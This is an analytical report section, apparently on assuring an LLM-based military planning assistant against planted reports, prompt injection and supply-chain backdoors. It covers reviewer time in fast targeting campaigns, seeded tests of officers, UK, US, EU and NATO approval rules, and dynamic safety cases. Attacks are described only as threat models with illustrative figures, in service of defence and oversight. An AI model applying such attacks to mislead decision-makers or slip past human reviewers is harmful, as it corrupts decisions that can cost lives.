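The headquarters also needs to know how often officers reject good rankings. With the invented rates for the input controls and the model, a corrupted ranking would appear about once in 57 days. If the assistant produces one ranking a day and an officer wrongly objects to one sound ranking in twenty, there will be about three false alarms for every real corruption. This may be acceptable if a false alarm takes half an hour to resolve. It would be much less acceptable if each one delayed a convoy, and staff would come under pressure to stop objecting.

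### How much time a fast campaign leaves

At a high enough tempo, even a skilled officer has no time to check anything. War on the Rocks claims that Central Command generated roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which works out to about one every 86 seconds. That is the rate for the whole operation. The time each reviewer had depends on how many people shared the work, which is unknown. Staff may also have reviewed some targets before the campaign began.

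Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. The last column of the table below is based on 20 reviewers, each working 24 hours a day, with only one reviewer needed per target. This scenario is an illustration, not an estimate of Central Command's staffing.

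| Rate given by War on the Rocks | Interval between targets or decisions | Time per reviewer with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | About 4 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day, a speed claimed by Project Maven | 17 seconds | Just under 6 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, a goal of intelligence officials | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

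Two twelve-hour shifts of ten people would halve the times in the last column. A reviewer with half an hour might have enough time to look at the imagery and check a list of protected sites, but a reviewer with 72 seconds could do little more than read the entry.

Military accounts emphasise who makes the decision. According to the legal magazine JUSTICE, the Israeli military's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, and Gospel, one of its targeting systems, supports human judgement and does not replace it. Kahn and colleagues write that in the American campaign against Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of hours or days. They also think that early reports about Lavender, another Israeli system, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on each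 strike. In their account, the results reflected the confidence level that commanders had agreed to accept. If that is right, giving each operator more time would not have solved the problem, because the important choice was which confidence level to accept.

Critics worry more about the conditions under which people decide. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, judgement becomes a matter of procedure. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that demand for targets grows as a campaign uses up its original list, typically after about two weeks. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated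 its model for compiling target lists. Rosen and Anderson-Samways complain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems have escaped scrutiny because officials presume the systems leave people in control.

Shereshevsky raises a different objection, which would apply even if every review were careful and every target lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and in the past armed forces lacked the staff to find and strike every one. Software largely removes that practical limit on destruction. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with software that generates 50 in a day. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and it concerns restraint more than corrupted advice, but it means that a high catch rate for errors cannot establish that oversight is adequate in every sense.

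The two accounts are compatible, since a commander can make every final decision and still have too little time or information to decide well. Records of how long reviewers took, how many targets they rejected and why would be better evidence on that point than further statements about who decides.

The officer in the invented headquarters has an easier task because he or she judges only one ranking a day. If the staff refreshed the ranking every hour, the results of the exercise would no longer apply. The claim's context should therefore state the maximum number of rankings one officer may handle in a shift.

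### Seeding false reports

The most direct evidence would come from showing officers false reports during ordinary work and counting how many corrupted rankings they catch. Officers should know that these tests happen but not when. This would answer the defeater that officers in the exercise had expected tampering. The tests may also keep officers alert, if people rely less blindly on aids that sometimes fail.

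Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives limited support for that hope. It tested the effect of financial incentives and immediate feedback on 450 people (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). According to Shaw and Nave, these measures may make people less likely to adopt the chatbot's errors, but wrong answers still reduced accuracy. The Australian experiment suggests that people who expect errors may instead stop using the advice altogether. The headquarters should therefore record how often officers reject sound rankings during the same period.

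Seeding is also slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that officers catch at least nine in ten corrupted rankings, the headquarters would need them to catch 29 in a row. At one a week, this would take almost seven months, and it would measure the staff as a group rather than any one officer. The seeds should include the best attacks the testers have found, since a test with crude forgeries would repeat the flaw in the original exercise. Somebody must also make sure that a seeded report never affects a real order. During operations, it may be safer to run the tests on a copy of the previous day's reports.

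A claim supported by this evidence might read:

> When officers work ordinary shifts, receive no warning, and handle no more than two rankings each, they catch at least nine in ten of the corruptions produced by the strongest attack known to the test team.

### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

The headquarters could require officers to write down their own ranking, with a reason, before they see the assistant's. Officers who then changed their ranking would have to explain why. The record would show how often officers abandon a sound judgement to follow the assistant, which an approval signature cannot show.

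In both aircraft experiments, every participant answered before receiving advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they answered, and its mistakes affected them strongly. The tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison doesn't show that answering first made the difference. Neither aircraft experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether recording a judgement first helps.

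Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A written first judgement does this only if the officer has read something other than the assistant's summary. In one practical version, the intelligence section would give the officer the 20 most important reports from the headquarters' own units. This takes time, and people may defend a first answer out of pride. It also gives no protection if the officer has already seen the enemy's story on the news.

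### Adding a second reviewer

If two officers each miss 20 per cent of corrupted rankings and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. In the example with 1,000 attempts, this would lower the chance of at least one success from 18 to about 4 per cent. But officers who trained together and read the same summary may well make the same mistakes. By the formula for overlapping guardrails, if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, both officers would miss about 10 per cent of corrupted rankings, and the chance of at least one success would also be about 10 per cent.

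A second officer can also mislead the first. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants who had done well in practice were less likely to change their answers, except when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst. In that case, participants changed their answers about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of skill. The second officer should therefore decide before learning what the first one thought.

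A second reviewer probably helps more by looking at different information than by giving another opinion on the same information. In the TAID Working Group's story, a teammate is watching video from another aircraft and can tell the operator what happened after her own picture fails. At the headquarters, one officer could work from the assistant's summary while another calls the units near the bridge. Adding a reviewer without adding staff leaves each person less time. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* also warns that when responsibility is spread across people, nobody fully answers for the machine's mistakes. Each reviewer should therefore sign for a specific check.

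### Training on failures

The results from West Point are the best argument for training. Cadets learn about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain this but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The difference could also arise because the academy selects its students, or because people who expect to command troops take such a task more seriously.

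Once the researchers controlled for membership of the West Point group, a person's knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. This counts against the simplest explanation, and it means a general course on how AI works may achieve little. The earlier survey suggests that such a course could even do harm if it took people only from ignorance to moderate familiarity.

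Training officers on the assistant's own failures is more promising, though it also needs testing. Officers could work through summaries that omit a caveat, present a rumour as fact or attach a correct figure to the wrong unit, and learn which checks would have exposed each error. In experiments with theatre-army staff officers at the US Army War College, LLMs were weak at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering material over long periods, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Newer models may have different weaknesses, so a course based on those findings could teach officers to look for the wrong errors.

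The headquarters could test whether the training works by giving it to half of its officers first and comparing the two halves on the same seeded rankings. It should repeat the comparison some months later, since officers may return to their old habits after a week. The TAID Working Group adds that operators must adjust their expectations whenever the system changes. An officer who has learned to spot one version's mistakes may be less prepared for the next version's mistakes.

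## What do defence authorities require before they approve such a system?

Several officials have to approve the assistant before the invented headquarters can use it in a campaign, and they look for different things. Evidence that satisfies the person responsible for network security may be of little use to a test team. National rules also differ, especially on whether they require an argument that the system can withstand attack or only test results.

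### Four decisions that people call approval

Certification is an independent body's statement that a product meets a written standard. An LLM cannot yet be certified as resistant to planted reports, because no widely accepted standard defines how much resistance is enough. A developer can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that covers the company's procedures, not the model.

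If a suitable standard called for an assurance case, the certifier would read all of it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports workshops on certifying machinery that uses AI, explains why this would be hard. Different auditors ought to reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria for an acceptable case are difficult to find. Auditors would also need to know safety engineering and data science. A supplier might withhold the internal details of its part of the case to protect trade secrets. For the headquarters, those details could include the supplier's training records, where a reviewer would look for a backdoor.

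Security accreditation allows a system to run on a particular network and hold information up to a particular classification. LLMs already receive it. The GenAI.mil models, for example, are cleared at Impact Level 5. The official who grants accreditation has good reason to read the claims about the threat model, the input controls and the supply chain, but can decide without asking whether the assistant's summaries are faithful to their sources.

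In an operational test, ordinary users try a system on realistic tasks in conditions like those of war. Testers can already run one on a system built around an LLM. They should read the assurance case before they plan the test, because its claims and their context determine what to measure. The results become evidence in the case, especially for the claim about the officer.

Finally, a named official, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the risk. The risk owner can do so for almost any system, even one with no certificate and mediocre test results, so an LLM can receive this approval. The risk owner should read the case after the other reviewers have finished, and needs to see the top goal, the agreed limit and every unresolved defeater. If the risk owner signs first because a campaign is about to begin, the reviewers will feel pressure to confirm a senior official's decision.

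### What the British directive requires

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Part 1 is a directive that applies to all ministry staff. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the latest. The ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

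The directive explicitly covers decision-support tools that develop courses of action, so it would apply to the headquarters assistant. It excludes common office software only where the risk from the resulting material is low, so an officer who pasted patrol reports into an office chatbot and asked for a ranking could not rely on the exclusion.

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. This table covers the paragraphs most relevant to an attack on the assistant. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system has been shown to perform acceptably.

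| Paragraph | Requirement | Force | Application to the invented headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Monitor performance in use; have an expert check output that supports risky decisions | Must monitor; should check | Log the rankings and name the expert who checks them |
| 193 | Consider how others are likely to behave, in both benign and adversarial conditions | Should | Include an enemy who plants reports |
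| 196 | Analyse risks peculiar to AI, such as data poisoning, as early as practicable | Must | Consider a backdoor before choosing a supplier |
| 197 | Analyse how an adversary could use misleading input to cause wrong output, and protect development data | Must | Analyse false reports and hidden instructions |
| 198 | Have as much confidence in bought AI as in AI the ministry builds | Must | Test the model where the supplier's evidence runs out |
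| 201 | Make suppliers argue that third-party software has not undermined confidence | Must | Obtain an argument from the company that built the system around the model |
| 206 | Do not adopt AI where the assurance process leaves too much risk | Must | Reject the assistant if the remaining doubts are too large |
| 208 | Compare the AI's risk with that of the process it replaces | May | Measure how often planted reports mislead staff who work by hand |
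| 209 | Assure behaviour outside the ODD where it can reasonably be expected, including through enemy action | Must | Decide what the assistant does when conditions change |

Paragraph 197 describes the headquarters' main problem almost exactly, although it does not mention prompt injection. It requires only an analysis, but other paragraphs require teams to put appropriate protections in place and to tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains. A case with well-kept defeaters would already list those vulnerabilities.

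### Buying a model nobody can fully inspect

The paragraphs on suppliers are the hardest to satisfy with a commercial LLM. Paragraph 201 contains the directive's clearest requirement for an argument, which is that suppliers provide "compelling arguments" for their use of third-party software. But the company that assembles the headquarters assistant may know little more about the model than the headquarters does. Paragraph 166 also requires the risk owner to be satisfied with the information available about an existing model, including its known errors and weaknesses, before anyone re-uses it.

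Paragraph 202 goes further, requiring that the origin of all the data used to train and test the model be assured and documented, partly to exclude vulnerabilities that an adversary has introduced. Developers train leading LLMs on text from across the web, and DARPA considers guaranteeing the integrity of such data probably intractable. Read literally, the paragraph would rule out all of these models.

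The UK Ministry of Defence lets a team that cannot comply with its directive tailor the requirements, provided that the team assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. This flexibility is realistic, but it means that a team can follow the directive without meeting its strictest supply-chain requirement. The headquarters should record any such exception in its assurance case as an open defeater, so that the risk owner sees it beside the claim it weakens.

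Before the directive was issued, CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, listed opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of bringing industry's AI into national security work. It added that nobody had yet made a concrete proposal for assurance that met the specific needs of British national security.

### When the doubt itself is a reason to refuse

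In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to specific lines of code. With AI, and machine learning in particular, that link is often lost, and individual outputs may be hard to predict. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the resulting uncertainty "assurance risk" (paragraph 206). Some applications will carry too much of this risk, and the ministry must not adopt AI for them.

This rule is useful because nobody has to prove that the system is dangerous. Suppose the specialists' best attack still gives the enemy a 59 per cent chance of causing at least one bad decision in a month, and the headquarters cannot agree on a safer design. The risk owner could refuse the assistant on that evidence, even though no enemy has attacked it. But JSP 936 provides no scale of dependability and leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate, so one command might accept a case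 that another would reject.

### Comparing the assistant with the people it replaces

Paragraph 208 may offer an easier standard. In the ministry's example of route planning, the risk of failure should be no greater than when a person planned the route. This is the marginal claim in Lee and colleagues' template, so the headquarters would again need a figure for staff working without the assistant.

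But a new system can have the same average risk as the old one and still be more dangerous, because its failures may coincide. Suppose that 20 headquarters rank courses of action by hand, and that each has a one in ten chance of being misled in a given month. If their mistakes are independent, about two will be misled each month, and the chance that all 20 will be is negligible. If they all use the same assistant, also with a one in ten monthly chance of failure, and one attack works everywhere, the average is still two a month, but there is a one in ten chance that all 20 are misled together. An enemy preparing an offensive would much prefer the second situation. A claim under paragraph 208 should therefore compare how failures coincide as well as how often they occur.

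### Conditions outside the design

For behaviour outside the ODD, the ministry distinguishes "fail safe" from "fail operational". Suppose the invented assistant normally handles 500 reports a day and suddenly receives 2,000, most of them from sites new to it. If it fails safe, it stops ranking and the staff work by hand, whereas if it fails operational, it keeps working in a reduced form, perhaps by ranking only from the headquarters' own reports.

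If the assistant stopped whenever it received inputs from outside its operational design domain (ODD), an enemy could switch it off by flooding the feed. Continuing in a reduced form is probably better here, provided that the screen makes the change obvious and officers have practised with it. Teams must demonstrate safe behaviour with inputs from outside the ODD, so the case needs evidence for whichever behaviour the headquarters chooses.

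The expert check in paragraph 180 is only a recommendation, and the ministry does not define who counts as an expert. A second officer reading the same summary might qualify, but the evidence on operators suggests that the expert should work from different information. A related recommendation, in paragraph 42, is to identify alternative sources of information and where they came from, which helps to show how strongly the AI may influence its operator.

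### How the safety standards apply

JSP 936 refers to two older defence standards. Def Stan 00-056 covers safety management for a whole system and is the source of the British requirement for a safety case. Def Stan 00-055 covers the system's programmable parts, including software. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that 00-055 covers machine learning but not other kinds of AI. An LLM is a product of machine learning, so 00-055 can apply to it.

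For a safety-related system, the supplier uses 00-055 to justify confidence in the software, and that evidence supports the system's safety case under 00-056. Paragraph 196 of JSP 936 also requires teams to include risks such as poisoning in the security parts of any relevant safety case.

People could disagree about whether the headquarters assistant is safety-related. A bad ranking could send a convoy over a weak bridge, and the ministry warns that believable but wrong output from LLMs may mislead operators into poor decisions. But a project manager might class the assistant as an information system because it has no moving parts and cannot fire anything. The headquarters might then never have to write a safety case, and the only compulsory argument might be the supplier's, about third-party software. The classification therefore deserves an independent check before the project begins.

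### Who signs in Britain

Every AI project needs an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood and impact of harm. The organisation that runs the project handles minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-level body, such as the committee that approves investments. The most serious go to the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses.

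This arrangement has a weakness because the UK Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval on residual risk, which assumes that controls are in place and working as intended. In the invented case, the monthly chance of a bad decision is about 65 per cent with the model alone and 10 per cent if the input controls and the officer perform as claimed. A headquarters that believes its own figures might rate the project as moderate risk and approve it locally. Outsiders would then not review the claims behind that rating, which are the ones that most need outside challenge. Reviewers could avoid this by also calculating the rating without the least certain control, and sending the case to the higher level if the two ratings differ.

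Each part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who supplies an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, that the organisation follows the rules. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the first year's statements, explains that these officers do not develop, test or certify systems, so they are not the approving officials. It also defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument. That comes closer to requiring an assurance case than anything in the directive's section on assurance.

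In the same report, all the officers identified the supply of qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge. Work to turn high-level policy into guidance for particular uses was still under way, and the organisations wanted more consistent contract terms. A headquarters may therefore have a clear duty to judge an argument without having anyone qualified to do so.

### What critics of the directive have found

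In *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of the JSP 936 directive and found eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and argument are adequate, how people work with AI, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary, they consider the directive a foundation for governance, but one that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. They worked from the directive's text, so their findings indicate where teams are likely to struggle but don't show how many projects have failed.

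The ministry has produced some guidance to support the directive. *Supporting Resources*, a list on a military ethics website, includes an ethical risk assessment toolkit as Part 2 of JSP 936. The law firm Burges Salmon describes an AI Practitioner's Handbook from the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's body for speeding up the use of AI. The handbook covers an AI system's life cycle and indicates what evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

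Better guidance won't help much if the buyer cannot evaluate the answers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that recent reforms have sped up British procurement but have not necessarily dealt with what is different about AI. It recommends contracts that suit how AI works, and a larger market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms. An outside firm could supply the skills the headquarters lacks, but only if the contract gives that firm access to the model and the supplier's records.

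### The AI Model Arena

The Defence AI Centre has also built a platform for comparing models, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* says it went live in March 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, describes how it is meant to work. Suppliers submit models, and the platform tests up to 100 at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security on defence tasks. Suppliers get feedback, and the most promising models go to procurement teams. The British company Advai and a government investment fund helped develop the platform.

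Testing every model under the same conditions should be more informative than reading suppliers' brochures. But the winner's measured attack success rate may be lower than its true rate because of luck. Suppose 100 models each have a true attack success rate of 2 per cent, and each faces 500 planted reports. By luck alone, the best result would typically be about three successful attacks, or 0.6 per cent. A buyer who quoted that figure in an assurance case would report less than a third of the true risk. The headquarters should test the winning model again on fresh attacks and use only the second result.

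The ministry says that fuller testing will follow the Arena before deployment, which is appropriate for a tool that selects models. It also says that automated evaluation will ultimately give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. That is hard to reconcile with the first claim, and doubtful for a decision-support system. A platform that tests models cannot show whether the headquarters' officers notice a missing caveat, or whether a liaison officer's account can add documents to the store. A good Arena result therefore supports one claim in the case, but most of the others need separate evidence.

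### The American authorization to operate

American officials rely heavily on the authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal decision to let an information system run and to accept the remaining risk. Before the decision, the system's team chooses suitable security controls, assessors check whether the controls work, and the team writes a plan for fixing the ones that don't. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a faster successor to this process, with more automation and constant monitoring.

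An authorization to operate (ATO) combines security accreditation with a named official's signature, but that official is mainly accepting a risk to networks, data and the operations that depend on them. Passwords, encryption and logs can all work perfectly while a planted news story leads the assistant to rank the better plan third. If the headquarters were American, it would need a second signature from someone responsible for the decisions that the assistant influences. The assurance case should name both people, because otherwise each may assume that the other has accepted the risk to those decisions.

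Programmes that buy software usually follow the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway, which is designed for frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well the pathway suits AI. They invented two programmes, one buying AI and the other buying conventional software, and traced both through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each point they recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what AI needs.

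The rules consistently supported modular work and general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing where a model came from, deciding when to retrain it, and detecting gradual loss of performance. Other Pentagon documents cover some of these points, but the pathway's own paperwork does not require programme offices to use them, so each office interprets them for itself. Most of the evidence the headquarters needs for its supply-chain claim falls under these neglected topics. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the existing documents. Their test used invented programmes, and experienced offices may do better than the written rules require.

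The pathway requires a test strategy and a cybersecurity strategy, and a programme could attach an assurance case to either. The template by Kapusta and colleagues would suit this because it groups training-data records, security reports and ethical reviews under explicit claims. But the template is optional, so an office in a hurry can skip it.

### Testing with real users

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, together with *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the policy for operational testing in general. US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users, to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable.

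That definition suits the headquarters assistant well. Typical users would be officers on ordinary shifts, and realistic combat conditions should include an enemy who tries to deceive them. Such a test would answer several of the recorded defeaters, particularly the objection that officers in the earlier exercise expected tampering. But it would cover only one group of officers and one set of attacks, so somebody would still have to argue from its result to the claim about a thirty-day campaign.

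The Pentagon has added guidance for earlier stages of testing. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains defence buyers, lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that a new manual on cyber testing during development applies to all the department's systems.

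In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational tests, cut by about half, to 46 people. Officials said that the office duplicated work done by the armed services, but its staff had less reason than anyone else in the Pentagon to want a programme to pass.

### What Congress and the Pentagon changed in 2026

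The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, addresses attacks on AI more directly than older rules do. Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with models and attacks through suppliers. It also ordered a framework of security requirements for companies that sell AI to the department, and a common method for assessing models, due by June 2027.

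These provisions should help security officials ask better questions about an LLM. They call for policies, controls and assessments, but not for a structured argument that connects them. A programme could therefore comply with each provision and still have the kind of gap Kapusta and colleagues describe, where every review passes but nobody examines the summary.

In January 2026, however, the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements Congress has not put into law. The board cannot waive a duty in the authorization act, but it could in principle waive a departmental testing procedure, and much of the detail about how to test AI is in departmental manuals and guidance. Anyone who waives such a requirement should have to record the waiver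 in the assurance case, with the name of the official who agreed to it.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, called for a test harness. A harness is software that runs the same tests on one system after another and records the results. The headquarters could use one to repeat the 2,000 planted reports on each new model overnight, and to search automatically for better attacks. This would make the 30-day target less reckless. Like the Model Arena, though, a harness supplies evidence only for the claim about the model, so the claims about staff and suppliers would need evidence from elsewhere.

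### The case for speed

Officials have a serious argument for faster approval. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026), the Defence Secretary and senior officials wrote that Britain would lose its operational advantage if its adversaries adopted AI faster. They want the most advanced models to be available at every security classification as soon as possible. A new taskforce will apply AI to areas including intelligence and planning, and the ministry will explore with the UK AI Security Institute how to evaluate any model quickly for any task.

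Delay can also make a system less secure. Some newer models resist attack much better than their predecessors, and an old model gives the enemy more time to find its weaknesses. A headquarters that spends a year approving one model may end up with something easier to attack than the product already on sale. If tired staff working by hand miss important reports, each month without the assistant also means more missed reports, which its test record won't show.

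Kapusta and colleagues add that approval can be slow without being careful. They attribute part of the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI to uncertainty about development, testing, assurance and requirements. If a programme's staff know at the start which claims they must support, they can collect the evidence as they build the system, without waiting for each reviewer to ask for something new.

### The case against it

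The main objection is that the most useful evidence takes longest to collect. At the invented headquarters, the specialists' search for the best attack took eight weeks, and the seeded tests of officers would take almost seven months. A 30-day limit would leave time mainly for quick tests, such as the fixed set of planted reports that gave the misleadingly low figure.

Rushing to adopt AI can also make operators less willing to question its output. The June letter calls for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use" of AI, by which its signatories presumably mean reluctance to try the tools at all. But the assurance case depends on officers who doubt what the assistant shows them, and a junior officer may find it hard to tell which scepticism is welcome. A command that rewards staff for using AI should give at least as much credit to those who catch its errors.

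The comparison with adversaries is also incomplete. Adopting AI faster is an advantage only if it improves decisions. If an enemy can steer the advice, the side that relies on it more will suffer more. Nobody can say in general whether faster adoption is worth the risk, because that depends on how much the assistant helps, how easily an enemy can corrupt it and whether a bad decision can be reversed.

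The best compromise is probably to approve a new model sooner for some uses than for others. After 30 days, the headquarters might let the new model draft summaries that officers check against the original reports, while the old model continues to rank courses of action. The new model would take over the ranking only when the evidence that takes longer to gather was ready. Claims that depend on enforced limits, such as the lack of any connection for sending orders, would largely carry over from the old model, so a command in a hurry has a strong reason to rely on such limits.

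### Europe and NATO

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies or operates them. National security remains the responsibility of member states. The act would apply if a ministry later used its headquarters assistant for civil emergencies. For high-risk civilian systems, the act requires resilience against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. It sets no equivalent requirement for a purely military system, even one that faces the same attacks from a far more capable opponent.

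The exclusion covers the military system, but a general-purpose model that the developer also sells to civilians must still meet the act's requirements for such models. Developers of the most capable models must carry out adversarial testing and document it for the EU's AI Office. A European headquarters could ask its supplier for the results, but the tests would probably concern large-scale public harms, so they would be of little use in judging how the system handles a doctored patrol report.

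The European Defence Agency has tried to fill the gap with a guideline on trustworthiness from its TAID Working Group. But the agency does not approve national systems, and defence ministries can ignore the guideline. Its influence will depend on whether they copy its recommendations into contracts.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and originally aimed to finish it that year. The standard was meant to help industry and institutions show that their projects respect international law and NATO's principles, which include reliability. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO also called for a common landscape for testing and evaluating AI. No LLM is publicly known to hold a NATO certificate of robustness against attack.

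A shared standard would help in a multinational headquarters, where officers from one country may act on a ranking that another country's system produced. At present, each government has to trust its ally's approval or repeat the work. Even sharing a short summary of the case would help if it listed the threat model, the agreed limit and the open defeaters. Governments may resist this because every recipient would also learn from the summary how to attack the system.

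### Who requires an argument, and who signs

| Authority and instrument | Argument or tests? | Who signs? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | An argument from suppliers about third-party software, plus tests and risk analysis | An official at the level set by the risk rating, up to the Second Permanent Secretary or a minister |
| UK Ministry of Defence, Def Stan 00-056 | An argument, in the form of a safety case, if the system is safety-related | The official responsible for the system's safety |
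| UK Ministry of Defence, AI Model Arena | Tests only | Nobody; it selects candidates for procurement |
| Pentagon, authorization to operate | Security controls and an assessment of them | The authorizing official |
| US Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | Tests | Test officials report the results; another official decides on fielding |
| US Congress, 2026 authorization act | Policies, controls and assessments | Left to the Pentagon |
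| EU, AI Act | Nothing for purely military systems; adversarial tests for the most capable general-purpose models | Nobody, for military use |
| European Defence Agency, trustworthiness guideline | Advice only | Nobody; each national ministry decides |
| NATO, responsible AI certification | A common standard, with no publicly known certificate for an LLM's robustness | National authorities, for their own systems |

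## What happens to the argument when the model, the threat or the mission changes?

The case for the invented headquarters assistant covers one version of the model, a fixed list of feeds, an enemy who can place five reports a day, and the task of ranking three courses of action. If any of these changes, some of the evidence no longer describes the system in use, even though the document still looks complete. Cases for LLMs go out of date quickly because suppliers release new models every few months, and the Pentagon wants to deploy them within 30 days.

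### Which evidence survives

Even if the model stays the same, attackers invent new methods, staff add documents to the store every day, and users find new tasks. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that Maven is spreading from intelligence into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. That may be efficient, but staff who need a fallback may find that their old tools are gone.

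The table shows how each kind of change affects the six sub-claims in the invented case. "Survives" means the headquarters can reuse the evidence after checking that its context still holds. "Repeat" means the method is still sound but staff must run it again. "Void" means the old result no longer supports the claim.

| Sub-claim and its evidence | New model | New attack | Larger document store | New task |
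|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model: analysis of routes | Survives, unless the model accepts new kinds of input | Void if the attack uses a route the analysis missed | Repeat: check who can add documents | Repeat: the enemy's aim may differ |
| Inputs: trial of 2,000 planted reports | Survives, if the filters don't use the model | Repeat | Survives for the news feed | Repeat for any new feeds |
| Model and guardrails: ranking test | Void | Repeat | Repeat: the model now receives different documents | Void |
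| Operator: exercise with 50 corrupted rankings | Repeat: the errors may look different | Repeat | Survives | Void |
| Monitoring: daily check and fallback drills | Drills survive; repeat the check | Repeat | Repeat the check; drills survive | Void |
| Supply chain: records and signatures | Void | Survives, unless the attack is a form of tampering | Survives for the model, but never covered documents | Survives, if no software changes |

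Even one void entry can leave the top goal without support, however good the other evidence is. Without a figure for the model, for example, nobody can calculate the monthly risk that the goal depends on.

A new task damages the argument most and is the easiest change to overlook. Suppose an officer starts asking the assistant how much fuel a brigade will need. Nobody has tested whether a planted report can shift that estimate or whether officers notice when it is wrong, and the risk owner has never set a limit for it. No official approved the change, because the officer only typed a different question. The headquarters should log the questions and have somebody check them each week for uses that the argument doesn't cover.

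The document store grows gradually, so no single addition seems worth a review. A simple rule would help, such as repeating the tests whenever the number of documents doubles or a new group gets permission to add them. If somebody records the change, software like the fortiss and IBM ontology can then list the affected claims.

### Dynamic safety cases

People have to revise most assurance cases by hand, which is slow. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes a remedy called dynamic safety cases, in which monitors keep checking whether a system meets its requirements after it enters use. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli coined the term, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

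A dynamic safety case ties a claim to a measurable indicator. When the indicator passes a set threshold, a named person must investigate whether the claim still holds and decide what the system may do in the meantime. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires such indicators. In 2024 Carlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

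Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. They derive indicators from the safety case and use the measurements to revise the risk assessment. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), this approach uses counts from operation to update an earlier probability estimate, then carries the revised estimate through the rest of the risk model.

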